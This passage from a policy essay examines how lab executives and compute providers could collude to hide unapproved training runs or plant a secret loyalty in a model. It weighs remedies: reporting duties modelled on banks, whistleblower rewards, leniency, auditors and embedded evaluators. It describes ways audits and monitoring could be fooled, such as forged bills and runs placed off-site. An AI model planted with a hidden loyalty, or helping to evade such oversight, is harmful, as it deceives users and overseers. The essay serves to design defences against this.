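The law may offer more recourse against a secret loyalty. An executive who plants one in a company's product breaches his duty to the company, and under Delaware law the company can sue an outsider who knowingly took part. If the lab sold the model as impartial, the executive might also have defrauded its customers. But the company would need to prove that the provider's leaders actually knew what he was doing. If he had told them the unrecorded run was a commercial shortcut, they might not be liable for the loyalty.

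A lab's board could close part of the gap without a new law by signing a contract that requires the provider to refuse any large run the board hasn't approved and to send its usage records to an independent director. Hiding a run would then breach the provider's contract as well as the lab's policy. The contract would have to let that director sue on the lab's behalf, because a chief executive who had colluded with the provider would be unlikely to sue it.

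### A duty like a bank's

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. The law protects them from customer lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to warn the customer. A similar rule for compute providers would outlaw advance warnings like those Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel.

Banks that neglect such a duty can also be prosecuted. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. One criminal network had moved more than $470 million through the bank, partly by giving its employees gift cards worth about $57,000. The gift cards cost a tiny fraction of the bank's penalty, which supports the earlier point that winning over a provider's staff can cost far less than compensating the company.

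The hardest choice is when to require the provider to report. Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, it could report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That works well if the provider is honest, but a colluding provider could claim that it had no suspicions. Requiring it to report every run above a certain size would remove this excuse. Omitting a run would then be a false report, which is easier to prove than a concealed suspicion.

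### Rewards for whistleblowers

A report of a collusive agreement will probably come from an employee of one of the two companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

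They compared industries to test the effect of financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive a share of the money the government recovers. The law covers much of American healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and only 14% elsewhere. The potential rewards probably explain much of the difference, though healthcare staff may also find fraud easier to recognise. Employees who expose fraud need some compensation, since 82% of the named employee whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

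If a reward raised each person's chance of revealing a hidden run from the earlier 2% to 6%, the chance that at least one of five people would talk would rise from about 10% to

1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%

That is more than the 20% needed to make a provider with a 10% stake report a skipped safety test. The 6% is an invented figure, because Dyck and colleagues compared shares of exposed frauds, not the chance that any one person would speak up.

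A reward scheme for AI whistleblowers would need its own funding. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, but a breach of a lab's own policy may produce no penalty to share. Under SB 53, even 30% of the maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which an engineer at a leading lab might earn in less than a year. A government could pay for the rewards with a levy on large training runs. The scheme should also accept reports from a provider's contractors, because they may install or repair the machines.

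### Leniency for the first to confess

A provider that has hidden one run has a strong reason to keep hiding it, as Bosch may have had after keeping quiet for several years. Competition authorities face a similar problem with companies that secretly fix prices, and many offer leniency to the first company to confess. In August 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for companies that came forward before it opened an investigation, and extended it to their cooperating employees.

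Nathan Miller estimated the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Since nobody can count undiscovered cartels, he modelled how the number of discoveries should change if the policy worked. It should jump at first, as existing cartels broke up, and later fall below its old level because fewer companies would form new ones. The department's cases from 1985 to 2005 followed that pattern. His estimates imply that the cartel detection rate rose by about 62% and the formation rate fell by about 59%. Other changes in enforcement during the 1990s may account for some of this.

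Leniency would do less for a provider whose customers would still leave. Take the provider with a 10% stake after it has hidden the skipped test, and suppose that fines and damages make up half of the $4 billion penalty. With leniency, confessing still costs it $2 billion in lost customers, less the $200 million reward. It gains by confessing only if

200 − 2,000 > 1,000 − 4,000p

where the amounts are in millions of dollars. This requires the chance of exposure, p, to be above 70%. Without leniency, confessing would never pay. Leniency therefore works best when an inspection has already begun and each company fears that the other will confess first.

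The American policy excludes a company that clearly led the scheme. A similar rule for AI would rightly deny leniency to a chief executive who had planted a secret loyalty, but then the provider need not fear that he would confess first. Offering leniency to individual engineers and managers at both companies would restore the fear that someone will confess first.

### Independent auditors and embedded evaluators

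An outside auditor could compare the lab's account of its training with the provider's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits in detail. The auditor would see how the lab trained its models and allocated its computing power, and would interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

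Collusion is this sort of deception, so a clean audit at today's level would be weak evidence against it. An auditor who asked the lab for the provider's bill might receive a forged one. Getting the bill directly from the provider would catch a lab acting alone, but not two companies that had agreed on their figures. To detect collusion, the auditor would need evidence that neither company controls.

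To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They propose standard terms to stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body to supervise auditors, like the one for American accounting firms. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such payment methods would help. If the provider is also under suspicion, the disclosures and waiting periods should cover it too.

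In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is present every day can notice a run while it is happening, whereas an annual auditor may arrive months later. Staff may also be more willing to confide in someone they know.

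A chief executive who wanted an unapproved run could place it in a provider's data centre, which evaluators embedded at the lab would not normally see. Embedding evaluators would be a stronger check on collusion if they could request usage records from every provider and visit the sites without the lab's permission. They would also need a contract that the chief executive could not cancel and the right to report to the board or a regulator. Evaluators who spend years among the lab's staff may come to share their loyalties, so the lab should rotate them.

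### Objections to monitoring providers

Labs reasonably fear giving outsiders more information. A rival who saw a list of large training runs could learn when a new model was coming and roughly how much it cost. Ordinary cloud customers have much less to worry about if the rules cover only the few companies that can afford such runs. Heim and colleagues would also limit the data that leaves the provider and use encryption to protect the rest.

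Inspection would be cheap compared with frontier training. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, the 60,000 chips in Heim and colleagues' example would cost about $260 million for 90 days, and a $1 million inspection would add less than 0.4%. Finding enough qualified inspectors may be harder than paying for them, and fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that codifying the White House accord would favour the companies that signed it, because they already have the staff and committees it requires. Exempting smaller training runs would reduce that advantage, but someone could plant secret loyalties in those runs too.

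Rules in one country may also push labs or providers to move to another. Heim and colleagues suggest that allied governments adopt similar rules, and that a provider report on a foreign customer to that customer's own government. Such reporting would reduce conflicts over privacy, but it would work poorly if that government had asked for the hidden run.

The strongest objection is that governments could abuse the monitoring. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked. A government with a live record of every large training run would know a lot about companies it might want to favour or punish. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*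 (2026) objected to the secrecy of the Trump administration's voluntary model reviews and urged the president to publish the framework for them.

The power to suspend a lab is more dangerous than the power to inspect it. When Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, the cloud providers were able to keep serving it. If the law had required them to cut off any lab the government named, he might have shut Anthropic down within days. A safer law would make providers report every large run automatically but require a court order before they suspended a customer. If a run seemed immediately dangerous, officials could ask for an emergency order lasting a few days, which the lab could contest before a judge.
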